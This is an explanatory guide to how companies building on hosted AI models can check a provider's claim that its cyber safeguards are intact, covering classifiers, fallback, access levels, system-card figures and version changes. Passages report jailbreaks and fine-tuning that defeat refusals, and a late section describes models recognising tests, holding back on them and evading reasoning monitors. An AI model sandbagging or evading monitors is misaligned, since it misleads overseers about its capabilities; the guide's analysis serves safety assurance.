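# How deployers can verify an AI provider's statement that its cyber safeguards are still in place

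## What a provider claims when it says its cyber safeguards are still in place

A cyber-safeguard attestation is an AI developer's formal statement that its protections against the use of its model to attack computer systems are in place. Companies that build products on the model depend on such statements because many of them can access it only over the internet and cannot inspect it. These statements matter more as models become more skilled. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage.

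The provider is the company that trains the model and decides what safeguards it has. The host runs the model on its servers. The host may be the provider itself, a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, or a reseller. The deployer builds or runs a product that sends requests to the host. Some deployers also modify the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes firms that fine-tune another company's model (train it further on their own examples) or otherwise modify it from firms that use it unchanged. Modifying a model can compromise the provider's safety features, so a provider can hardly vouch for a model that a deployer has retrained.

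A deployer of a hosted model sees only its own requests, the model's answers and whatever documents the provider shares. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response from one of its recent Claude models names the model that produced it and, if a safety filter stopped the request, usually gives a category such as "cyber". But those labels come from the same servers as the answer. The deployer cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), the filters, their thresholds or any risk rating on the customer's account. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber agencies of five countries advise organisations to verify that external components come from trusted sources and are up to date. This is easier with software that a firm can download than with a model it can only query.

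Larkfield, an invented firm, sells a code-review assistant. When customers' programmers submit code changes, the assistant sends each change to a hosted model, Corvus 2, and returns comments on bugs and security flaws. Larkfield does not fine-tune the model and reaches it through a cloud platform. This work is close to what cyber safeguards restrict, because explaining why a flaw is dangerous goes partway to explaining how to exploit it. When a customer asks how Larkfield knows that the assistant cannot help attackers, Larkfield can offer only one sentence, signed by an officer of the provider: "The cyber safeguards on Corvus 2 have not been removed or degraded."

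### The layers of cyber safeguards

Developers typically combine several kinds of protection, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes as complementary layers. The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned from its main body of text, the developer trains it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it declines harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the model keeps its underlying ability to attack systems. Further training can undo refusal training, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals, can defeat it without any training. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data, but defenders need much of the same knowledge.

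Even this layer can vary between customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes training Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two customers can therefore get different responses to the same prompt, even though the model's weights are the same.

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks or flags some of them. Developers may ask a language model whether a text is harmful, or train a dedicated model for the job. The kind of classifier that needs the least compute, a linear probe, detects telltale patterns in the main model's internal computations, and developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of that model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Claude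 Opus 5 and 5.5 check every user request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. In a product like Larkfield's, a customer's own file could therefore trigger a classifier. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers may flag requests for exploit generation and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), but it permits scanning source code for vulnerabilities.

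When a classifier flags a request, the service can refuse it or fall back to a different, usually weaker, model. Anthropic's own apps fall back by default, with Opus 4.8 answering cyber requests flagged on Opus 5 or 5.5. API customers have to turn fallback on. A deployer can miss the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. On the API, later turns of a conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour after a fallback. Those turns carry no handoff marker, so the deployer has to check the field that names the answering model.

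Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account may temporarily lose access to the model if its suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a deployer labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers under zero data retention, an arrangement that limits how much of their traffic the provider keeps.

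Identity checks and access levels determine how strictly the other layers apply to each customer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels for security professionals who pass its checks. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access extends to authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access extends to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI approves access under its comparable Daybreak program for a particular organisation, project, model and product, and notes that the model's name alone grants no access.

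Only two of these layers, refusal training and any filtering of the training data, are built into the model's weights. Classifiers, fallback rules, monitoring, identity checks and access levels run outside the model, on servers that the provider or host controls. A provider can change any of them without changing the model or its name. It can also sell models with different outer layers. For example, Claude Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that Claude Fable 5 has, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

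### What an attestation is

As used here, an attestation is a formal statement by the provider that something is true of its model or service. It relies on the provider's word and doesn't require an outsider to have examined anything.

A warranty is a contract term in which the provider promises that a fact is true, and the customer has a legal claim if it is not. An attestation made in a letter can become a warranty if the contract includes it. A certificate is an outside body's declaration that an organisation or product meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management. An audit opinion is an independent auditor's conclusion after testing evidence against stated criteria. Cloud companies often commission a SOC 2 Type II report, which contains such an opinion on their controls over a period of months. Accountants call this work an attestation engagement,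 so a deployer who sees the word "attestation" in a report should check who made the statement. The word also has a separate meaning in hardware, where an attestation is a processor's signed record of the code it has loaded.

Anthropic distinguishes between these forms of evidence when it requests them from others. Organisations that want Red Team Access must attest that they have certain security controls, including background checks and restrictions on outbound network traffic. An in-house team must also supply proof of its company's security program, which can be a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. Anthropic asks for links that it can check independently and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. Larkfield has no comparable evidence from its own provider.

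### Six claims in one sentence

The sentence that Larkfield holds has one subject and two verbs, but a reader who relies on it takes it to mean six things:

1. Larkfield's requests go to the model that the provider means by "Corvus 2".
2. Certain safeguards exist on that model and are switched on.
3. Their settings for Larkfield's account are the ones the provider has in mind.
4. They work to some stated standard.
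5. Nothing relevant has changed since some date.
6. All of this holds for the host that Larkfield uses and for customers like Larkfield.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Corvus 2's classifiers may run on every request, but Larkfield's account may have looser settings than the provider's standard ones, perhaps because Larkfield's security staff once enrolled it in a program for penetration testers. The letter would still be accurate about the model in general.

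A claim that safeguards are operating is also different from a claim that they are effective. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for help with a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing. The office accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, which limits what can be concluded about any one of them. The tests still show that safeguards can activate without preventing users from getting harmful help.

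The outer layers change quickly. Anthropic's verification program had a single level of access before its revision of 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the earlier rules, under which approval lifted blocks on work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on ransomware code. An undated statement that "the safeguards" are unchanged could refer to the rules before or after the October revision.

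Safeguards also differ between hosts. Anthropic says that Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the verification program requires by default. In June 2026, *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described Anthropic's server-side fallback as available only on the company's own API. On Bedrock and two other cloud platforms, the tool ignored the setting and gave a warning. Safeguards can also differ between one company's products. OpenAI applies different cyber safeguards in its API than in Codex, its programming tool. Larkfield buys through a cloud platform, so a statement that is true of the provider's own API may not describe the service Larkfield gets.

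### When a safeguard counts as degraded

Whether a safeguard has been "removed" can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cyber classifier runs on Larkfield's requests, once the parties have named the layer, the account and the host. Saying that a safeguard has been "degraded" is a comparison, and it has no meaning until someone specifies a baseline, a measure and a tolerance.

Suppose the measure is the share of a fixed set of misuse requests that the service stops. Write *s*₀ for that share on the baseline date, *s*₁ for the share today, and *d* for the largest drop that both sides agree to ignore. The safeguards have degraded if

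*s*₁ < *s*₀ − *d*.

Suppose Corvus 2 and its filters stopped 940 of 1,000 such requests on 1 July 2026 and the tolerance is two percentage points. The floor is then 920, so a result of 925 today passes and 915 fails. Without a tolerance, 939 would count as degradation, even though a single request can easily go the other way by chance.

Whether a safeguard has improved or worsened can depend on how it is measured. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are still adjusting their classifiers to interrupt less legitimate work. As in any detection system, a looser threshold wrongly blocks fewer honest programmers but may let more attackers through. A provider could therefore call such a change a refinement in good faith, while a deployer worried about misuse could call it degradation.

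Published figures alone seldom show whether a provider's cyber safeguards are still in place. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two models, whereas an attestation needs to compare one service at two dates. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model without the production safeguards, so they covered only one layer. The attack prompts in the card's fixed-prompt tests came from models instructed to break earlier GPT models, which OpenAI says is why those earlier models score lower. OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of them, and that safety scores from previous cards are generally not directly comparable because graders, datasets and policies change. A deployer who compared last year's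 published percentage with this year's could therefore find a decline, or miss one, for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

### The sentence rewritten

Larkfield could ask its provider to replace the one sentence with six clauses. All the names and numbers below are invented. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model.

| Claim | Clause in the new attestation | What would show it to be false |
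|---|---|---|
| Which model | "Every request from Larkfield's project goes to the Corvus 2 snapshot of 15 June 2026. After a cyber flag, Corvus 1 may answer, and the response then names Corvus 1." | A response or server log that names any other model |
| Which safeguards | "The snapshot has the refusal training that its system card describes. Cyber classifiers, currently release 7, read every request and every answer. Account monitoring is on." | A configuration record in which one of these is missing |
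| Settings for the account | "The project has the standard access level, with no exemption from any cyber block." | An account record that contains an exemption |
| How well they work | "With all safeguards on, the service stops at least 92% of the 1,000 requests in version 3 of our misuse test. On 1 July 2026 it stopped 94%." | A rerun of the same test that falls below 92% |
| Since when | "Since 1 July 2026 we have changed only the classifiers, and each new release met the 92% floor before we used it." | A dated record of another change, or a release without a test result |
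| For which hosts and customers | "These statements hold for our own API and for the cloud platform that Larkfield uses, for all customers with the standard access level." | A listed host that does not support one of the safeguards |

The clause on time deliberately permits new classifier releases. Developers patch their defences as people find new jailbreaks, so a promise to freeze the classifiers would soon leave Larkfield with worse protection. With a minimum performance level and a dated list of changes, Larkfield can check the safeguards while developers keep patching them.

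The provider has a fair reason to keep the test requests and classifier thresholds private, since they would help an attacker. It can still give the test a version number, state how many requests the test contains and report the result. Larkfield could check parts of the new text from its own side of the connection, starting with the model name on each response. It would need the provider's cooperation, or someone else with access, to check the configuration records and test results.

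## The provider's own reports of offensive-capability and safeguard testing

Many providers publish some of their test results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, testing and safeguards. Larkfield can start there before it asks its provider for anything private. The cyber chapter of a card usually mixes two kinds of test. A capability test measures how well a model can attack computer systems, and testers often switch the safeguards off to measure its full ability. A safeguard test measures how often the safeguards stop misuse and how often they block legitimate work, so they have to be on.

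A 90% score means the model is dangerous if the test measures offensive capability, but means the service is fairly well protected if the test measures the share of misuse requests stopped. Readers also have to check which safeguards were on for each figure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports some jailbreak tests on the main model alone and others on the model together with its safeguards.

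Cards also change after release. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates that month. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that OpenAI had misconfigured, and added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to those two models. A deployer should save a dated copy of any card it relies on and check the change log before quoting it. Anthropic (2026) keeps short model summaries that point readers to the full cards on its Transparency Hub.

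### Capability tests and the providers' thresholds

OpenAI uses capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
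- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By the card's release, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had treated all three models in the previous family as High, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

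The table shows some of the capability tests behind the Astra decision. The ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the rest come from OpenAI's card.

| Test | Task | Attempts or budget | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into attacks | Five attempts per flaw, with credit for partial progress | 100% |
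| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws to run unauthorised code | A cap on output length but none on time | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 compiled programs without their source code | Four attempts per program | 99.2% |
| Browser test | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser | Up to 64 subagents; 29 hours, then 12 more | A working attack on the official release |
| Operating-system test | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened system | Up to 64 subagents; under 12 hours | A working attack that gave a local user extra privileges |

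The perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks because, OpenAI warns, Astra may have seen some of these old flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of attempts on a test with flaws from those months. Memory explains at most part of the gap between the two scores, because ExploitBench also combines five attempts and gives credit for partial progress.

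The threshold decision also involved weighing mixed evidence. In tests by Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI brought in, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did in the browser test. The model's attack first succeeded against a build that turned out to lack some production protections, so the experts had it adapt the attack to the official release.

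In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists three areas under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. It reports cyber tests in a separate section. Anthropic sets cyber safeguards largely by comparing models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it reports five capability tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It places Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5, and finds that Opus 5 is much further behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Because Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 in some cases, Anthropic decided to give default users safeguards resembling those on Fable 5, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 5* by the blogger thezvi. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks,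 so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Both companies thus use capability results to choose safeguards. A deployer can infer from a "Critical" rating or a place in the ranking how strong the protections should be, but not whether they are running or whether they work.

### Why a capability score says nothing about whether safeguards remain

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards, as two configurations of one model. A capability test with all safeguards off should therefore give both the same score, apart from random variation, and that score would not change if Anthropic removed Fable 5's safeguards. A low score would not show that safeguards are in place either, since a weak model with no safeguards can also score badly.

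If a model fails a capability test with safeguards on, the result does not show whether the model refused, a classifier stopped it or it lacked the skill. The description "classifiers on" can also be misleading. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes classifiers that ran on users' exchanges without blocking them, because Anthropic had limited the release to trusted defenders. It also gives the model's score on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, as 100%. Neither that score nor the classifier setup for trusted defenders would help a deployer predict whether safeguards would block a general customer's request.

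OpenAI's next release shows that a model's exploit score does not reveal changes in its safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on the test of recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In early tests it was also less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and tightened the default restrictions, and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

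The same confusion can arise when outsiders publish alarming results. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the model, with its cyber safeguards off, beat a simulated company network in all 12 of the UK institute's attempts. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits. Both statements can be true because they concern different configurations.

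### What providers publish about safeguard performance

The most useful figures in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card are the shares of requests the model completed at two access levels, the default and Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue, a level of OpenAI's program for verified defenders, permits more security work.

| Type of request | Model | Default | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
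| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, or simulated attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Since each row keeps the model fixed, most of the gap between the columns should come from the safeguards. The figures still need some care, because a model can fail to complete a request for lack of skill. Suppose the two columns used the same requests, and that Daybreak Blue shows roughly what Astra can do. The default safeguards then prevented

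1 − 2.4 / 92 ≈ 97%

of the exploit work that Astra would otherwise have completed, and about 90% of the red-teaming. The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on red-teaming is 88%.

These figures also measure how much the safeguards hinder honest users. OpenAI ran the tests to check that its safeguards still allow defensive work, and a defender who needs to confirm a flaw gets little help at the default level. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the requests to discover, analyse and patch vulnerabilities. That 100% may not apply to a firm like Larkfield, whose assistant does similar work, because it was measured at an access level that Larkfield may not have.

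OpenAI also publishes an Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which covers riskier requests such as chaining exploits and bypassing login systems. The Next Web gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model for approved security researchers, completed 95.0%. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports 3.5% for Astra through Daybreak Blue. How strongly this suggests that Astra's safeguards let more through than Sol's depends partly on the size of the test. With 200 requests, the two Daybreak Blue rates would mean seven completions for Astra and four for Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 requests, they would mean 175 and 100, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

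The card also reports an average cyber safety score. OpenAI rates each test run from 0, for clearly disallowed behaviour, to 1, for safe behaviour, and averages the ratings across eight sources of chats and simulated tasks. This average can hide the most serious failures, because a score of 0.95 could mean that every run scored 0.95 or that 95% of runs scored 1 and 5% scored 0.

The safeguards outside the model are tested separately. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cyber or biological topics, and a second model, trained to apply the company's safety policy, blocks responses it judges high-risk. The test examples include borderline cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic ones. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the resulting rates do not estimate how often the system errs in everyday use. Opus 5 has a similar two-stage design,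 according to the security vendor NeuralTrust: a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. Opus 5 allows searches for flaws in source code at every access level but blocks them in compiled programs. Larkfield can use that description to learn how the safeguards should treat its code reviews, but it would need a measured error rate to know how often they work as described.

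The third kind of evidence is red-teaming of the safeguards. When OpenAI retried known jailbreaks on Astra, it found no material regressions, and earlier cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added mitigations. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria consider how many prohibited requests a jailbreak works on and how much of its skill the model keeps, so some harmful requests may still have succeeded.

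The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if it holds against every attempt in the attacker's budget. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the defence would survive *n* attempts with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, a defence that stops 99% of them would stop all of 10 attempts about 90% of the time, but all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from earlier answers, so these figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A deployer therefore shouldn't compare two refusal rates until it knows how many tries each attacker had. OpenAI discloses some of its testing effort, reporting that one portion of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone.

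A good safeguard report gives both the share of misuse blocked and the share of legitimate work allowed, so a deployer can see whether stronger protection also blocks more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological safeguards, reported both. The service refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%.

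Even a detailed card leaves things out. OpenAI describes its safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal report, parts of which it withholds because they could help attackers. It also withholds the product names, detailed configurations and attack mechanics from its browser and operating-system tests, since some systems may remain unpatched. These reasons are sound, but a deployer can't repeat the tests without the missing details. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5 defines the safeguards by reference to Fable 5, so a reader needs a second card to learn what they are.

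### Fields that tie a report to a service

A published percentage is useful to deployers once they can connect the test to the service they buy. Eight fields are enough for a first check. The table gives these fields for one result, Astra's completion of proof-of-concept exploits, using OpenAI's card. The last column lists what deployers should confirm before relying on the result.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra card | What to confirm |
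|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra | The exact snapshot tested, and whether the deployer's requests go to it |
| Date | Card published 3 September 2026; revisions through 29 September | The day the test ran |
| Safeguard configuration | Default safeguards, compared with those under Daybreak Blue | Which classifier release ran, and whether the deployer's host and interface have it |
| Access level | Default and Daybreak Blue | The level on the deployer's own account |
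| Test set | Requests to create proof-of-concept exploits | The version of the set, and whether later reports use the same one |
| Number of runs | Results of 2.4% and 92% | How many requests, and how many tries at each |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals for the fixed-prompt jailbreak tests | An interval for this result |
| Changes made after testing | A change log for the card | A log of changes to the classifiers, thresholds and access rules |

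The configuration field should include the interface because safeguards can depend on it. Astra has a monitor that checks whether the model is acting outside a user's instructions, such as by moving data without authorisation. OpenAI applies it in its Responses API but not in its older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some Responses API requests that leave no lasting record of the conversation, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the work. A deployer's programmer could therefore lose a protection by rewriting one API call, even if the model's name stays the same.

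Larkfield's rewritten attestation covers most of these fields, but it omits the confidence interval and whether each request was tried once or several times. Larkfield would need both to judge whether a later score of 92.5% was a real decline from 94%.

### When a new version inherits an older version's results

Providers seldom repeat every test for every release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. Anthropic matched Opus 5's safeguards to Fable 5's, with one change for source-code work. Reusing a design that has already worked is sensible, and retesting everything for a small update would delay fixes.

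An older model's test results carry over to a new model most reliably as an upper limit on capability. If the new model does worse than the older one across a good range of attack tests, protections strong enough for the older model should be strong enough for the new one. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way about Sonnet 5. The argument assumes that the protections work equally well on the new model, an assumption that can fail in several ways.

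Training can weaken refusals even when the provider has not changed its policy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted refusals on both GPT-6.2 models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI would have missed these regressions if it had relied on GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak results instead of testing the new models. Results for classifiers that read a model's internal activity do not carry over either, because these classifiers need retraining for each model. A provider that says a new model has "the same classifier" can therefore only mean that the classifier has the same design.

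A more capable model also makes each safeguard failure more serious, so risk can rise even if the block rate stays the same. Suppose the safeguards let through 5% of requests to exploit a flaw in both the old and new versions. If the model's success rate on those requests rises from 31.5% to 53.5%, the share of all requests that end in a working exploit rises from about 1.6% to 2.7%. The 5% is invented, and the calculation treats the two rates as independent.

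Access rules can also change with the version. On GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue raised completion of proof-of-concept exploits to 92%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned at launch to offer reduced cyber refusals only to a smaller group approved for Daybreak Red, according to passages thezvi quotes. A security firm with Daybreak Blue access could not assume that the 92% still applied after upgrading.

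A policy change can alter a provider's score on a safeguard test. Suppose a misuse test of 1,000 requests includes 100 searches for flaws in source code, and the service used to block all 100. If the provider decided to permit this work, as Anthropic did on Opus 5, its score would fall by 10 percentage points even though its safeguards had not weakened. A fair report would include the old score, the score on the 900 requests that are still prohibited, and the reason for the change. Larkfield would welcome the new policy because fewer of its customers' reviews would be blocked.

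A safeguard can change even without a new model. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help detect new kinds of cyberattack. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that business customers can now store the data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data and alerts both Anthropic and the customer to possible attacks, but Anthropic cannot open the transcripts. The change improves privacy but may slow Anthropic's investigations, because it has to rely on the customer to look into an alert. A deployer reading test results from before the change would need to ask whether those results still apply to the monitoring it now gets.

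### Selective reporting

The provider chooses the tests, grades many of the answers and decides what to publish. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, complains that much of the leading developers' evaluation data remains private. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in outside testing, but OpenAI's own description of its internal safeguards report also shows that the public sees only part of the evidence.

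A provider can report results selectively without acting in bad faith. For the Astra card, OpenAI retired two cyber tests that it had used to assess High capability, because models had come to score near the maximum, and replaced a third test with newer ones. It changed the scoring of ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard, which slightly raised the scores. It also replaced the public grader for SEC-bench Pro with its own, after finding that the public one often failed to identify the cause of a flaw correctly. Each decision has a reasonable explanation, but together they make it hard for a deployer to track one measure across models, and a provider that wanted to hide a decline could make similar choices.

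Providers sometimes disclose unfavourable results. OpenAI disclosed the jailbreak regressions in GPT-6.2 and admitted that its stricter limits obstruct legitimate research. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that leaked answers had affected some test problems, and that 8 of 11 remained correct when it reran them without the leaks. These admissions make the published figures more credible, but deployers can't tell from them whether the providers kept other unfavourable results private.

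Larkfield could reduce the problem by asking the provider to commit to naming its misuse tests before the next release, reporting every result, and running any old test alongside its replacement at least once. With both scores for the same model version, Larkfield could tell a change in the safeguards from a change in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A provider can report every result honestly and still overstate its safeguards if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Anthropic found fewer written signs in Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5. It added that further analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could still often tell tests from real use, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

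OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, who suspects that the newer model held back on some biology tests. He infers this from uneven scores, which could also come from a model that had not improved in biology. The evidence that models can hold back when told to is firmer. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model was able to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

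A model that recognizes it is being tested may underperform on a capability test, which would make it look less dangerous than it is and could lead the provider to choose weaker safeguards. It may also refuse more often during a safeguard test, which would make the protections look stronger than they are.

This can even reverse a comparison between versions. Suppose Corvus 2 recognises 60% of the requests in its provider's misuse test. The service stops 98% of those and 88% of the others:

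0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 88% = 94%.

The next version recognises 90% of the test requests. The service still stops 98% of those, but only 80% of the others:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%.

The reported score has risen by about two points while protection in ordinary use has fallen by eight. Larkfield's 92% floor would not detect the decline. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the provider could easily measure the recognition rates. Still, a deployer should be cautious about small improvements in the reported score when a provider also reports more evaluation awareness.

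The outer safeguards are less affected when the main model recognises a test. A classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same result either way, but one that reads the answer can still be affected because the model may answer differently.

OpenAI has responded by qualifying its claims and making its tests more realistic. On 9 September it revised the Astra card to stress that it measures only the awareness a model expresses in its written reasoning, and that observing no failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings. For its cyber safety tests, it now builds some simulated tasks from records of real use, which it considers much more realistic than its earlier synthetic tasks. A deployer can ask for separate results on these tasks. If the service stops far less misuse on them than on obviously artificial prompts, the lower figure is the safer guide to how well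 it will stop misuse in customers' hands.

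## Version names, change notices and access levels

Before relying on a provider's test figures, Larkfield has to confirm that its requests reach the version that was tested and get the same safeguards. It can check the model name in its code, the labels on each response, the provider's change notices and its account settings.

### From a model name to an answer

When Larkfield's software asks for a review, it sends the code change, a model name and a key that identifies its account. The order of what follows varies between hosts, but the steps are broadly these:

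1. The host looks up the name. A snapshot name leads to one fixed version, and an alias leads to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it.
2. The host checks the account. The key, the project it belongs to and sometimes a setting in the request determine the access level.
3. A router sends the request to a group of servers, perhaps in another region.
4. Classifiers read the request. In many services they also read the answer as the model writes it.
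5. The model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling software picks one. This repeats until the answer is complete.
6. If a classifier flags the exchange, the host returns a refusal or passes the request to a fallback model. The host then labels the response and returns it.

OpenAI warns customers of its cyber access program that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their approved access. Two firms that request the same alias may therefore reach different models.

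Requests can also go to more places than a customer expects. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page in Amazon Web Services' manual for Bedrock, a request sent from Northern Virginia under the US routing option may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. Customers can retrieve the current list of destinations, but it does not show which server handled a particular request.

### What the labels on a response reveal

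If a response from Anthropic gives the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber", Larkfield knows that a cyber classifier ran on that request, under its own account, at that moment. A fallback marked "cyber" is equally good evidence, because only a classifier's decision triggers Anthropic's fallback, whereas an overloaded main model produces an error. A lack of flags is much weaker evidence, because Larkfield would see no flags if the classifier were off or if it were on and no requests were suspicious.

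Refusals are easy to miss because they arrive with HTTP 200, the web's ordinary code for success, so a dashboard that counts errors won't show them. AWS tells customers to plan for refusals as a normal kind of response, because Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. Refusals that come from the model's own training are harder to count. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for its cyber program distinguishes system-level messages, which block or reroute a request, from cases in which the model responds but declines to help. To count those cases, Larkfield's software would have to interpret the text of the answer.

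Deployers also need to log fallbacks carefully. When Anthropic streams an answer, it sends the text piece by piece as the model writes. If a classifier interrupts the answer partway through, another model finishes it, but the opening message still names the model the customer requested. The full list of attempts comes at the end of the stream, and it also shows which later turns went straight to the fallback model without a handoff marker. A log that saves only the opening message would therefore credit some answers to the wrong model.

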